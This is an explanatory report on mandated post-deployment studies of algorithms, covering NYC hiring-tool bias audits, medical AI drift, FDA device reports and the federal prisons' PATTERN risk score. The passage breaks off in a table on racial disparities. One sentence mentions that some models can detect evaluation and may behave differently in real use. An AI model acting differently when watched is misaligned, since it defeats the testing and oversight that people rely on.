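# What legally required studies of algorithms in use have found

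## What these studies are and how to judge them

Several governments now require studies of certain algorithms after they go into use. These algorithms rank job applicants, predict which prisoners will reoffend and which borrowers will repay, read medical scans, drive cars, and choose what people see on large online platforms. The newest addition is frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI among the documents that explicitly require monitoring after release.

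A post-deployment study evaluates a system using evidence from its actual use, after it has been put on the market or into service. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report for the US standards agency NIST, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) treat a system as deployed once it enters "at least partial working operation", so a trial run on one hospital ward would count. A study is legally required if a statute, a regulation or a regulator's order obliges someone to do it.

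Testing before release differs from these studies because developers mostly do it in controlled settings. Voluntary company research can use real evidence, but the company picks the question and can withhold unfavorable results. Participants in NIST's workshops told Rao and colleagues that firms lack incentives to report incidents and that much of the relevant information is proprietary. An investigation after a scandal can examine a known harm in depth, but it leaves out systems that never made the news. A standing legal duty can also cover systems that nobody suspects.

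According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), New York City's hiring law requires a yearly audit using data from the tool's real use, but lets the auditor use test data when there is too little real-use data. An audit on test data can therefore satisfy the law, but it is not a post-deployment study in the sense used here.

### What use shows that testing cannot

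A test before release covers only the people the developer could find. The US National Academies note that serious problems with a medical device can become evident only after marketing, when the device reaches many more patients, including different kinds of patients. A fault that affects one patient in 5,000 has about a 90 percent chance of not appearing in a trial of 500. Results can also depend on which patients are tested. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, cites a pneumonia detector that had learned quirks of particular hospitals along with signs of disease. It did well in internal tests, but its performance then varied widely between hospitals.

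An unchanged system's performance can also shift because the world around it has changed, which is called drift. *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems* distinguishes two forms. In dataset drift, the inputs change, for instance when a laboratory buys new instruments and its measurements shift. In concept drift, the link between inputs and outcomes changes, for instance when new treatment guidelines alter which patients do badly.

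Kopanitsa followed four AI systems in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody altered the models or their thresholds. System A made 1.24 million predictions of which inpatients would need intensive care within 24 hours. Two measures, AUROC and calibration, describe how well it performed. AUROC is the chance that the system gives a higher score to a patient who deteriorates than to one who does not; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how well the predicted risks match what happens. If a system is well calibrated, about 20 percent of the patients given a 20 percent risk deteriorate. A calibration slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower slope means the predictions are too extreme.

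| System A | AUROC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|
| Validation before deployment | 0.82 | 1.01 |
| First six months of use | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| After six months | 0.78 | 0.71 |

So the system still ranked patients fairly well, but the risks it reported became inaccurate. That matters on a ward where staff act once a risk passes a fixed threshold. The decline was only weakly associated with patient demographics, and much more strongly with missing inputs and late data, such as laboratory values still pending when the system ran. These associations come from four anonymous systems and do not establish causes.

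It remains unclear how common drift is, so each tool has to be checked for it. *High Time for Pathology AI* calls drift a risk, not an inevitability. The review cites a study that found degradation in 91 percent of 128 combinations of models and datasets, but warns that this figure is not the share of tools that will degrade.

Users can also make a system's results unexpectedly different. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Some used a chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they would use at home, mostly internet search. When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases. People using the same models named one in fewer than 34.5 percent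 of cases, which was worse than the control group.

The transcripts explain part of the gap. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out information the model needed. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds of conversations or more, but users often left it out of their answers. Neither exam-style benchmarks nor simulated patients predicted these problems.

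The models in that experiment are old, and the participants were acting out a scenario rather than worrying about their own symptoms. It was also a controlled trial that a developer could run before release, so better testing would catch some of what shows up in use, though not drift. Another limit on testing, according to Rao and colleagues, is that some models can detect that they are being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in real use.

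### What the laws ask for

The duties differ a good deal in what somebody has to produce.

- A published calculation: employers in New York City who screen candidates with software must post the results of a yearly bias audit, which works out how often the tool favours applicants of each sex and race.
- Reports of single harmful events: manufacturers of medical devices in the United States must send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) an adverse event report when a product may have played a part in a death, a serious injury or a malfunction, and the agency posts these reports in the database described in FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*.
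- A study ordered by a regulator: the same agency can order a manufacturer to collect data on a marketed device, to help answer what FDA (2021) calls "important public health questions" about its safety and effectiveness.
- A yearly re-test by government: the US Congress's *First Step Act of 2018* makes the Attorney General validate and publish, every year, the system that scores federal prisoners' risk of reoffending.
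- A one-off study for a legislature: a 2003 law made federal agencies study how credit scores affect people's access to credit, which led to the Federal Reserve Board's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007).
- A self-written risk assessment with an outside audit: the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) has very large online platforms assess, at least yearly, the risks that their services pose to society, and the European Union also makes them undergo an annual independent audit.

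The evaluator (whoever carries out the study) can be the company, an auditor, a regulator or an outside researcher. *AI Model Registries* (2024) contrasts fields where government does the monitoring itself, such as vehicle safety, with fields that leave it to industry. Leaving it to industry uses systems that companies already run, but provides less oversight.

The effort involved also varies. An ordered device study must meet the US regulatory definition of postmarket surveillance, which is "active, systematic, scientifically valid collection, analysis, and interpretation of data", according to the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations. Someone therefore has to seek out the data, whereas the adverse event database is a passive system that collects the reports people submit.

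### Five tests of a usable finding

A finding is usable if it is new, concerns an identified system, rests on sound measurement, and is specific enough for someone to act on. Five tests help to judge whether a law has produced any usable findings. The examples in this part are invented unless they come with a source.

Coverage is the share of the systems targeted by a law that someone has studied. Suppose 500 landlords in a city screen tenants with software, and a law requires each of them to publish a yearly study. Twelve do, and all twelve studies look fine. Coverage is 2.4 percent, and because the twelve more or less selected themselves, the worst software is probably in use among the other 488. Calculating coverage requires a list of everyone who uses such software, and a law that lets firms decide for themselves whether it applies to them will not produce one.

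Outcome data are records of what happened, which can be used to check an algorithm's outputs. For example, a bank's software might approve 600 of 1,000 loan applicants and predict that 50 of the 600 will default. If the bank's records show 90 defaults two years later, the software predicted too few. Without those records, a study could only count approvals and refusals, which might reveal a gap between groups but not whether the predictions were right. The records also contain no outcomes for the 400 refused applicants, some of whom would have repaid.

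Outcome data also arrive late. Kopanitsa's hospitals recorded the outcome of a deterioration alert within one to three days, but a confirmed diagnosis took two to eight weeks. A study can fail this test only because it was done too early.

A rate of harm is a count of harms divided by a denominator, which is the number of uses, people or miles. Suppose a regulator receives ten reports in a year that a phone app for checking moles missed a cancer. If people used the app 2,000 times, that is one reported miss in 200 uses, and somebody should probably withdraw it. If they used it 20 million times, it is one in 2 million. The regulator can't tell these cases apart from the number of reports alone. Nor can it use that number alone to compare apps. Suppose a rival app has forty reports from 400,000 uses, or one in 10,000. If the first app had 2,000 uses, it has a quarter as many reports as the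 rival but fifty times the rate.

Unreported failures make this worse. Roughly,

reports = uses × failure rate × share of failures that anyone reports

and the regulator knows only the left-hand side. A newspaper story that doubles people's readiness to complain will double the count while the app stays exactly as it was. FDA is frank about this: it warns readers not to use its device reports to work out rates, to follow rates over time or to compare devices, and among the reasons it gives are under-reporting and the lack of information on how often people use a device. The reports still have value, since one good description of a failure that nobody had imagined can start an inquiry. They just cannot give its frequency. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* treats usage data and incident data as separate categories of information for frontier models, and a rate needs both.

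Attribution is the ability to tie a result to one system, one version and one user organisation. For example, suppose two employers use the same hiring tool. The first advances 450 of 900 women and 450 of 900 men, and the second advances 20 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men. The usual measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. For women, it is 1.0 at the first employer and 0.4 at the second. Pooling the data hides the second employer's problem, because women then advance at 47 percent and men at 50 percent, a ratio of 0.94, which would worry few people.

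FDA notes that a report of a single event does not by itself show that the device caused or contributed to the harm. Even good research may not identify the product involved. Kopanitsa had outcome data and a full count of predictions but anonymised the four systems, so another hospital with the same product cannot tell from the study that it should check.

The last test is whether anyone acted on the result. Suppose a study finds that a translation tool drops the word "not" from one in 500 hospital leaflets. Patients will keep getting the leaflets if the finding is posted on a web page that no one is assigned to read, but hospitals will stop using the tool that week if the rules require them to suspend it above one error in 1,000. Existing laws differ widely on this. New York City's law requires no specific action on the results of a bias audit, although other laws still forbid discrimination.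 The *First Step Act* requires the Attorney General to make the revisions he judges appropriate, including ones that reduce any disparities found.

The link to action may matter. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) argues that monitoring in other industries has worked better when its findings were followed up. Healthcare has plenty of advice to monitor AI, but *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* found that thresholds for action and lines of accountability remain poorly specified. Action is still an imperfect test of a study, because authorities sometimes ignore sound findings or act on weak ones.

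### Obeying the law without finding anything

A study can meet every legal requirement and still fail these tests. The clearest example comes from a neighbouring field. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) examined five audits of software that US forensic laboratories use to judge whether a suspect's DNA could be part of a crime-scene sample. Laboratories run these audits before they use the software in casework, so the audits are not post-deployment studies, but post-deployment studies can fall short in the same way.

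A published standard sets out what such an audit must contain, partly so that the laboratory learns where the software fails and then bars its use on samples of that kind. All five audits could count as compliant, yet they did not describe errors as failures, set no such limits, and left out details that an outsider would need to check their claims. Jin and colleagues trace this partly to the standard's wording, which calls for laboratories to "address" or "consider" some matters rather than test them. At least one US court has counted compliance with the standard as a reason to admit the software's output as evidence. Critics use the term "audit washing" for an audit that lends credibility to a system it did not really examine.

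Both clean and uninformative results can be published as "no problems found", so readers need to distinguish them. A result is clean if the study found no fault but very likely would have found one had it existed. It is uninformative if the study would probably have had the same result whether or not the fault existed.

Sample size often determines how much these studies can show. Suppose a tool fails once in 100 uses. A study that checks 30 uses has a 74 percent chance of seeing no failures, so finding none means little. In a study of 1,000 uses, that chance is below one in 20,000. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, zero failures in 30 uses is compatible with a true failure rate of almost 10 percent, while zero in 1,000 rules out rates above about 0.3 percent.

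A large sample does not help, though, if the evaluator measures the wrong thing. Workshop participants complained to Rao and colleagues about the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data are easy to get. Over the first six months, across hundreds of thousands of predictions, System A's AUROC fell only from 0.82 to 0.81, but its calibration slope fell to 0.88. A hospital that watched only the AUROC could have declared the system sound.

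## Bias audits of hiring tools in New York City

New York City's hiring law, Local Law 144, took effect in July 2023. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) report in *Null Compliance* that this made the city the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial software. The City Council passed the law in late 2021, but the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces it, went through two rounds of public comment and two postponements before finalizing the rules.

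The audits cover only sex and race. Nobody has to check whether a tool disadvantages older, pregnant or disabled applicants, or whether the people it favours do the job well. The audits therefore use no outcome data, and a tool that picked applicants at random would do very well in one.

### Which tools count and what employers must publish

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics, data analytics or artificial intelligence to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in hiring or promotion. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a tool meets that standard under the city's rules only if the employer relies on its output alone, weighs that output more heavily than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions based on human judgment or other factors.

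Wright and colleagues point out that the law can cover software at one employer but not at another, and that each employer decides for itself whether the law applies. Suppose two firms buy the same résumé-ranking software. One bases half of its decision on the ranking and a quarter each on a written test and an interview, while the other gives all three equal weight. Only the first firm needs an audit.

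The duties fall on employers and employment agencies, although most employers lease their tools from software companies. A city can regulate employers within it but not a developer based elsewhere. An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year. The auditor may not have a financial stake in the company other than the fee, but the fee still gives the auditor an incentive to please the client.

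The employer then has to post a summary of the results on the jobs pages of its website. The summary gives the rates and ratios explained below, the number of applicants whose sex or race is unknown, and the date when the employer started using the tool. The employer must also tell applicants that it will use a tool and what the tool assesses. Applicants can ask for a different kind of assessment, but Wright and colleagues read the law as requiring the employer to offer one only where some other law does. Violations cost $500 to $1,500 each per day.

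### How the calculation works

Some tools sort applicants into those who advance and those who do not, while others give every applicant a score. The law has a rate for each kind:

selection rate = applicants in the group who advance ÷ all applicants in the group

scoring rate = applicants in the group who score above the median ÷ all applicants in the group

The median is the middle score in the whole sample, so about half of all applicants score above it. The auditor calculates the share of applicants who score above the median for each sex, each racial category and each combination of the two, then divides each share by the highest group's share to get the impact ratio.

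*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4. The men's impact ratio is 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1, and the women's is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8.

The figure of 0.8 matters because of the four-fifths rule, a convention in US employment law. Federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, which means that a hiring procedure disadvantages a group, whether or not anyone intended it. With 40 women advancing, the example just meets the rule. With 39, the ratio would be 0.78, and the employer might have to justify the procedure. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces workplace discrimination law, calls the rule "merely a rule of thumb". An employer can sometimes justify a lower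 ratio by showing that the tool measures something the job needs, and an employer with a higher ratio can still be sued.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, though the published ratio would be evidence for anyone who wanted to sue under another law.

One weakness of the impact ratio is that it compares how often each group scores above the median. Gerchick and colleagues call this unrealistic because employers choose their own cut-offs. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each score above the median. The audit would report an impact ratio of 1, even if the employer interviewed only the top 20 scorers and 16 of them were men. In that case, 16 percent of men and 4 percent of women would get an interview, a ratio of 0.25.

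The other is chance. Suppose a tool advances half of a large group of White applicants and, in the long run, would advance half of Native American applicants too. If only ten Native Americans apply, there is a 17 percent chance that three or fewer advance, which would make the ratio 0.6 or lower. The city's rules let auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2 percent of the data, which removes some of these flukes but also leaves those groups' ratios unreported. Wright and colleagues found 20 percent of ratios missing for this reason, mostly those of Indigenous applicants.

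### What the published audits reported

Gerchick and colleagues, a team from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and several universities, tried to collect every audit that employers, vendors and auditors had published between July 2023 and early November 2024. This took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central collection. Some employers had posted a new audit at the old one's web address, which erased the old one. The team found 44 reports containing 116 separate audits, since one report can cover several tools or kinds of job.

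In 53 percent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together. White applicants were not always the favoured group. In 41 percent of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-White group's rate was less than four-fifths of the White rate, while the rest showed no such clear pattern.

Wright and colleagues collected 13 distinct reports in autumn 2023, which contained 386 impact ratios. They write that 96 percent of the ratios were above 0.8, but they also count only nine below it, which would make the share nearly 98 percent. Their result is compatible with the seemingly opposite one from Gerchick and colleagues, who counted audits with at least one low ratio rather than individual ratios.

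An audit can report up to 23 ratios, covering two sexes, seven racial categories and their 14 combinations. If it reports 18, and each has a 4 percent chance of being below 0.8, the chance that at least one is below 0.8 is 1 − 0.96¹⁸, or 52 percent. This is close to 53 percent partly by luck, since ratios within an audit are not independent and the two samples differ. But it shows that about half of all audits can contain a ratio below 0.8 even when almost all individual ratios are 0.8 or higher.

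Neither percentage measures how many tools discriminate. A single low ratio among 18 may come from a group of ten people, and the law does not require a significance test. A set of high ratios may come from bad data, which was common.

### Applicants of unknown race or sex

Applicants do not have to state their race or sex, and many do not. The auditor leaves them out of the rates and reports their number. In 83 percent of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected, this information was missing for some applicants, and in several it was missing for far more applicants than had given it.

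To see how much this could matter, the team worked out how far each ratio could move. Take one group, and let *n* be its known applicants, *s* the number of those who advanced, and *x* the number of applicants whose group is unknown. Now assume that all *x* belong to this group. The group then has *n* + *x* applicants. Its rate is lowest if none of the unknown applicants advanced and highest if all of them did, so

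*s* ÷ (*n* + *x*) ≤ the group's true rate ≤ (*s* + *x*) ÷ (*n* + *x*)

Dividing both ends by the rate of the most-selected group, which the team holds fixed, gives the range for the impact ratio.

In the earlier example, 40 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men advanced. Suppose there were also 50 applicants of unknown sex, and all were in fact women. The women's true rate would be between 40 ÷ 150 = 0.27, if none of them advanced, and 90 ÷ 150 = 0.60, if all did. With the men's rate at 0.5, the true impact ratio would be between 0.53 and 1.2. The published ratio would still be 0.8, although women could be at a serious disadvantage or have a moderate advantage.

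Assuming that every unknown applicant is a woman is extreme, so the team also tried assuming that the unknown applicants have the same mix of groups as the known ones. In the example, 25 of the 50 would then be women. An auditor could also narrow the range by reporting how many of the unknown applicants advanced, as Gerchick and colleagues recommend. Suppose 20 of the 50 did. The result would be worst for women if the women among the 50 were exactly the 30 who were turned down, and best if they were exactly the 20 who advanced.

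| What the auditor assumes or knows about the 50 | Lowest ratio for women | Highest ratio for women |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; leaves them out, as the law allows | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| All are women | 0.53 | 1.20 |
| Half are women, as among the known applicants | 0.64 | 1.04 |
| 20 of them advanced; any of them could be women | 0.62 | 1.00 |

The men's rate is 0.5 in every row. This is a simplification, because some of the unknown applicants could be men who advanced, and counting them would raise the rate.

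Among the real audits that gave the number of applicants whose demographic group was unknown, 70 percent of impact ratios could be below 0.8 in the extreme case, or 28 percent if those applicants have the same mix of groups as the rest. Gerchick and colleagues doubt that they do, because of research on who withholds this information. Both figures include ratios already reported as below 0.8. The actual share is unknown, and the missing data could equally mean that the true ratios are better than the published ones. For very small groups, a few blank forms are enough to make the published ratio meaningless.

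### Invented applicants and pooled employers

About three quarters of the reports used data from real hiring, 16 percent used test data, and the researchers could not tell which kind the remaining 9 percent used.

Some of the test data had no visible connection to the tool. In at least one case, the applicants' scores came from Python's standard random number generator. Random scores don't depend on an applicant's group, so apart from chance the impact ratios will be close to 1 whatever the real tool does, and the audit is uninformative. In other test data, every group had exactly the same selection rate. One audit that relied entirely on test data came with a dashboard that marked results green, yellow or red, and every result was green.

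When audits used real data, readers often couldn't tell which employers the data came from. The rules let an auditor pool data from several employers that use the same tool. Wright and colleagues read the rules as requiring the employer to add its own data to the pool, but Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of a given employer's data an audit contained. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington each posted reports on tools from the vendor HireVue, and some of the results were identical, probably because they came from the same analysis. That may well be legal, but a JetBlue applicant learns little from an average that may include Pfizer's applicants.

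*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses a much larger dataset, with records of about 4.2 million applications from the vendor pymetrics, whose software recommends applicants based on how they play a set of online games. The applications went to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Across all of them, the software recommended 52.5 percent of Black applicants and 58.3 percent of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90. The other groups' ratios were also above 0.8. Pooled figures like these can hide differences between positions.

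The researchers then looked at each position separately, as US guidelines on discrimination do. They counted adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. Among the positions with enough applicants who had stated their race, 17.6 percent showed adverse impact on Black applicants. In hundreds of such tests, some results will be significant by chance, and correcting for this lowered the share to 10.6 percent. About a quarter of all applications from Black applicants went to positions that showed adverse impact on them.

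In *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026), Bana explains that a model might select too many members of a group for warehouse jobs and too few for finance jobs, and the average would still look balanced.

This was independent research, not an audit under Local Law 144, and the data end before the law took effect. About 60 percent of the applicants had not stated their race, so the missing-data problem applies here too. Still, the vendor's records were sufficient for a position-by-position analysis, which the city's law does not require. Gerchick and colleagues could not identify the job in question in 62 percent of the audits they collected.

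### Employers with no audit

To find out how many employers had published bias audits and notices to applicants, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students act as job seekers in October and November 2023. The students searched the websites, LinkedIn pages and Indeed pages of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. After the researchers followed up, the count was 18 bias audits and 13 notices. Only 11 employers had published both.

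About 5 percent of these employers had an audit that someone could find. The share among all New York employers may be lower, because the sample consisted largely of firms that hire Cornell graduates and was drawn from a list that included firms an earlier search had already linked to audits. Gerchick and colleagues later found audits for about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies. They contrast this with an industry estimate that more than 98 percent of those companies use applicant-tracking software, but the comparison is rough because much of this software probably falls outside the legal definition.

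Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance" and say that nobody can conclude from it that 95 percent of employers were breaking the law. An employer without a visible audit may not use a hiring tool, may have decided that its tool doesn't count, or may never have heard of the law. It may still be looking for an auditor, or it may have had an audit done but kept it private or posted it where nobody would look. Only some of these are violations, and researchers can't tell them apart from outside. They can count the employers that comply but can't calculate a compliance rate, because they don't know how many employers the law applies to. Coverage, the first test for a usable finding, is therefore unknowable under this law as it stands.

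Of 26 employers that replied to a survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer had posted an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that the law did not cover its tool.

There is some evidence that employers hold back bad results. In a companion study, auditors told researchers that many tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues also know of one employer that took down an audit with low ratios in two demographic categories. The employer did not reply when they asked about it.

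The researchers' explanation is that publishing an audit can be riskier than withholding it. The highest fine for a single continuing violation is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a federal discrimination case can cost much more. An employer's lawyer could reasonably advise it to break the city's law rather than publish evidence for such a case. The researchers say their data do not prove this. But low ratios were rare in the reports they found, which fits the explanation, so the published audits probably make hiring tools look fairer than they are.

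### What the law did produce

Before 2023, this law did not require vendors or employers to publish anything about how their tools treated different groups. Figures for dozens of tools are now public, and Gerchick and colleagues have put them into an open dataset. The format also has an advantage over most reports of harmful events, because it includes the number of applicants behind each selection rate.

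An auditing industry has also developed. Gerchick and colleagues counted 11 firms, which are now available to do audits under other laws. Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to do good inside companies, by making employers measure what their tools do and ask whether they need them. They have a little evidence for this, from an employer that told them it uses such tools elsewhere but no longer for jobs in New York City. Its applicants may not be better off, because the people who now read the applications may be more biased than the software, and no law makes the employer publish a bias audit of those people.

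A low impact ratio is a usable finding when the audit names the tool and the job, uses the employer's own data and includes few applicants whose race or sex is unknown. The employer can look for the cause or change its cut-off, and a rejected applicant can show the finding to a lawyer. However, readers can seldom confirm all of these conditions from the published summary.

Readers also cannot easily follow a tool over time. The researchers could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023, and some successors seemed to use data from the same period as the earlier report. If a report gives no version number, a changed ratio could reflect new applicants, a new cut-off or new software.

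Several of these faults have known remedies. Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers register each audit with the city before using a tool, keep old audits online, state the tool's version and publish the range of results possible given the missing data. They concede that many of their proposals would be hard to put into practice. Wright and colleagues would define a covered tool by what it does, regardless of how the employer says it uses the result. For instance, the definition could include any system that reduces an applicant to a score or rank. This approach would remove most of the employer's discretion and make it at least possible to count covered employers.

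### Enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement system "ineffective", as DLA Piper reports.

The city mostly waited for complaints. That is a weak method here, since a rejected applicant rarely knows that software had a part in the decision, let alone whether the law covers it. Complaints also got lost. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's telephone line for the public, and 75 percent never reached the enforcement agency. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that one test caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. (Both work for DCI Consulting Group, which itself carries out bias audits under the law, including some of those with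 identical results.)

The agency had also reviewed 32 companies on its own initiative and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. The agency's reviewers had not used its workbook for such checks or asked the city's technology office for help.

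The 32 companies came from lists that Cornell and the ACLU had published of companies with bias audits. The agency therefore checked only employers that had published something, and not the much larger number that had published nothing. According to the Comptroller, the agency has the power to investigate on its own initiative but rarely uses it, whereas Wright and colleagues had believed that the law gave it no such power.

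The city replied that there was no evidence of widespread violations and that it lacked the resources to do much more than respond to complaints. The first claim is hard to believe because nobody knows which employers the law covers. The city accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools. It refused to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate all 17 potential violations. Those refusals matter more than the promises because they change nothing for employers without audits.

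Sam Levine, who had a reputation for aggressive enforcement at the Federal Trade Commission, has since become the agency's commissioner. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) described his approach to AI as stressing enforcement of existing laws. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's note from November, reports that the agency has more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a separate study of how algorithmic tools affect employees. It is unclear how much of the agency's new capacity will go to bias audits, since Levine's other priorities include personalised pricing, hidden fees and subscriptions that are hard to cancel.

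## The yearly re-test of the US federal prisons' risk score

New York's hiring audits use no outcome data, so they cannot show whether a tool picks the right people. The US government does have outcome data for PATTERN (Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs), a score it gives to everyone in federal prison. The score predicts whether a prisoner will reoffend within three years of release and helps determine how much early-release credit the prisoner can earn.

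The First Step Act ordered the Department of Justice to create the score and requires a yearly validation of it. The National Institute of Justice's *2020 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) reprints the law's requirements: a statistical validation, a check that the score depends on things that can change in prison, and a comparison of reoffending rates among "similarly classified prisoners" to find unwarranted disparities between demographic groups. The National Institute of Justice, the department's research agency, hired two outside researchers, Rhys Hester and Ryan Labrecque, to do this work. The Federal Bureau of Prisons, which uses the score, is also part of the department.

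### How a prisoner's record becomes a risk level

PATTERN has four point scales, which score men and women separately for general and violent reoffending. The scales use 15 items, including age, criminal record, behaviour in prison and completed courses. On the general scale for men, being under 26 adds 35 points, a long criminal record adds up to 40, and completing courses subtracts up to 12. The total on each scale places the prisoner at minimum, low, medium or high risk, and the bureau uses the higher of the general and violent levels.

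An example is a 28-year-old man with a high school diploma, an untreated drug problem, a moderately long criminal record and no history of violence or trouble in prison. Under the current rules he gets 28 points for his age and 24 for his record, minus 2 for the diploma. His total of 50 is in the medium range, which runs from 40 to 54. If he completes residential drug treatment (minus 4) and at least four other courses (minus 9), his total drops to 37, which is low. His violent score is low both before and after.

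The line between low and medium risk matters most. According to the National Institute of Justice's *2022 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2023), prisoners with eligible offences earn 10 days of credit for every 30 days of successful participation in courses and other approved activities. Those at minimum or low risk earn 15 days if their risk has not gone up over two assessments, which adds up to about 60 more days of credit over a full year.

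### Errors in the code

Hester and Labrecque started in August 2020 and had the original data, the programming code and the documentation. The developers had a 210-day deadline and lost part of that time to a government shutdown.

Some of the errors were typos in the published scoring tables, one of which doubled the points for criminal record on the women's violent scale. Others were more serious, because the developers had built variables wrongly before estimating how many points each should carry. They counted taking part in a course as completing it, and each day of work in the federal prison industries as a separate completed work programme. They also used people's age at release, although prison staff score people by their age at assessment.

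An error in one variable can distort the weights of all the others, so the consultants reran the developers' procedure with corrected variables. This changed 37 of the 60 possible weights (15 items on each of four scales). The consultants then applied the old version and a provisional corrected one to everyone in custody on November 28, 2020. The bureau's researchers independently did the same calculation and got the same results.

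Of 122,891 men, 5,130 (4.2 percent) crossed the line between low and medium risk. The old version had rated 2,793 of them too high and 2,337 too low. Among the women, 348 (4.5 percent) crossed the line.

The consultants found the errors because they could read the code. The usual measure of accuracy, the AUC (another name for the AUROC), would not have revealed them. The department had reported AUCs of .77 to .79 for the flawed version, and the corrected version later had AUCs of .75 to .79.

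### The response to the first review

In a text posted on January 20, 2021, the department promised to reassess the 14,170 people whose risk level differed between the two versions. In a revised text, it explained that the Attorney General had not approved the corrected version, and it promised only to fix the typos and reassess the 1,745 people whose levels the typos had changed. The department did not adopt the corrected weights until April 2022, 15 months after the review.

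The department said the errors had not affected anyone's ability to earn credits, because the pandemic had kept prisoners from taking courses. But the bureau had also used the score, among other factors, to choose prisoners for home confinement during the pandemic, and the department's defence does not cover those decisions.

The first review also put off the validation and the check for disparities until the score had been corrected. Both appeared 11 months later in the National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021), which also reported another problem. Prison staff had been filling in the scoring forms by hand, and when the bureau's researchers recalculated the levels by computer, more than 20 percent of people in custody had a different level from the one on file. That is about twice the share whose level changed because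 of the wrong weights.

Staff had recorded only the final level, so the researchers had to get paper forms from regional offices to see what had gone wrong. Mistakes were most common in complicated items, such as disciplinary reports and courses. The bureau switched to automatic scoring in August 2021, the most complete fix prompted by any finding in these reviews.

### Accuracy among people released in 2019

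The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (August 2024) covers 40,293 people who left federal prison between October 2018 and September 2019, or 94 percent of the releases that the consultants set out to study. Most of the others had entered prison before September 2006, when the bureau kept some of the necessary records differently.

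The consultants followed these people for three years. They counted any return to federal custody or any new arrest as reoffending, but excluded arrests for traffic offences other than drunk driving. By this measure, 44.8 percent reoffended.

For scores from the last assessment before release, the AUC was between .745 and .776, depending on the scale and the length of follow-up. So if you picked at random one person who reoffended and one who did not, PATTERN would have given the first a higher score about three times out of four. The risk levels also separated people well. Among men, 10 percent of those at minimum risk reoffended, compared with 31 percent at low, 59 percent at medium and 78 percent at high. Still, about a third of the men at medium or high risk did not reoffend.

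Prisoners can also lower their scores, as the law intended. Between the first and last assessments, men's general scores fell by 7.5 points on average, and only 2.4 of those points came from getting older. Men who moved to a lower risk level reoffended less often (36 percent) than men who stayed at the same level (47 percent) or moved up (65 percent). These differences do not show that the courses work, since men who complete courses may have been less likely to reoffend anyway.

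The main limitation is that PATTERN only came into use in January 2020, after all of these people had left prison, so the consultants calculated their scores afterwards from prison records. An advantage is that the scores could not have influenced the outcomes by changing anyone's release date. But this method misses problems that arise in daily use, such as the hand-scoring errors, which the bureau found by checking the levels staff had assigned.

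### Differences between Black and white prisoners

The false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders whom the score had placed at medium or high risk. On the general scale, it was 41 percent for Black men and 19 percent for white men.

| Men released in fiscal 2019, general scale | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within three years | 43% | 50% |
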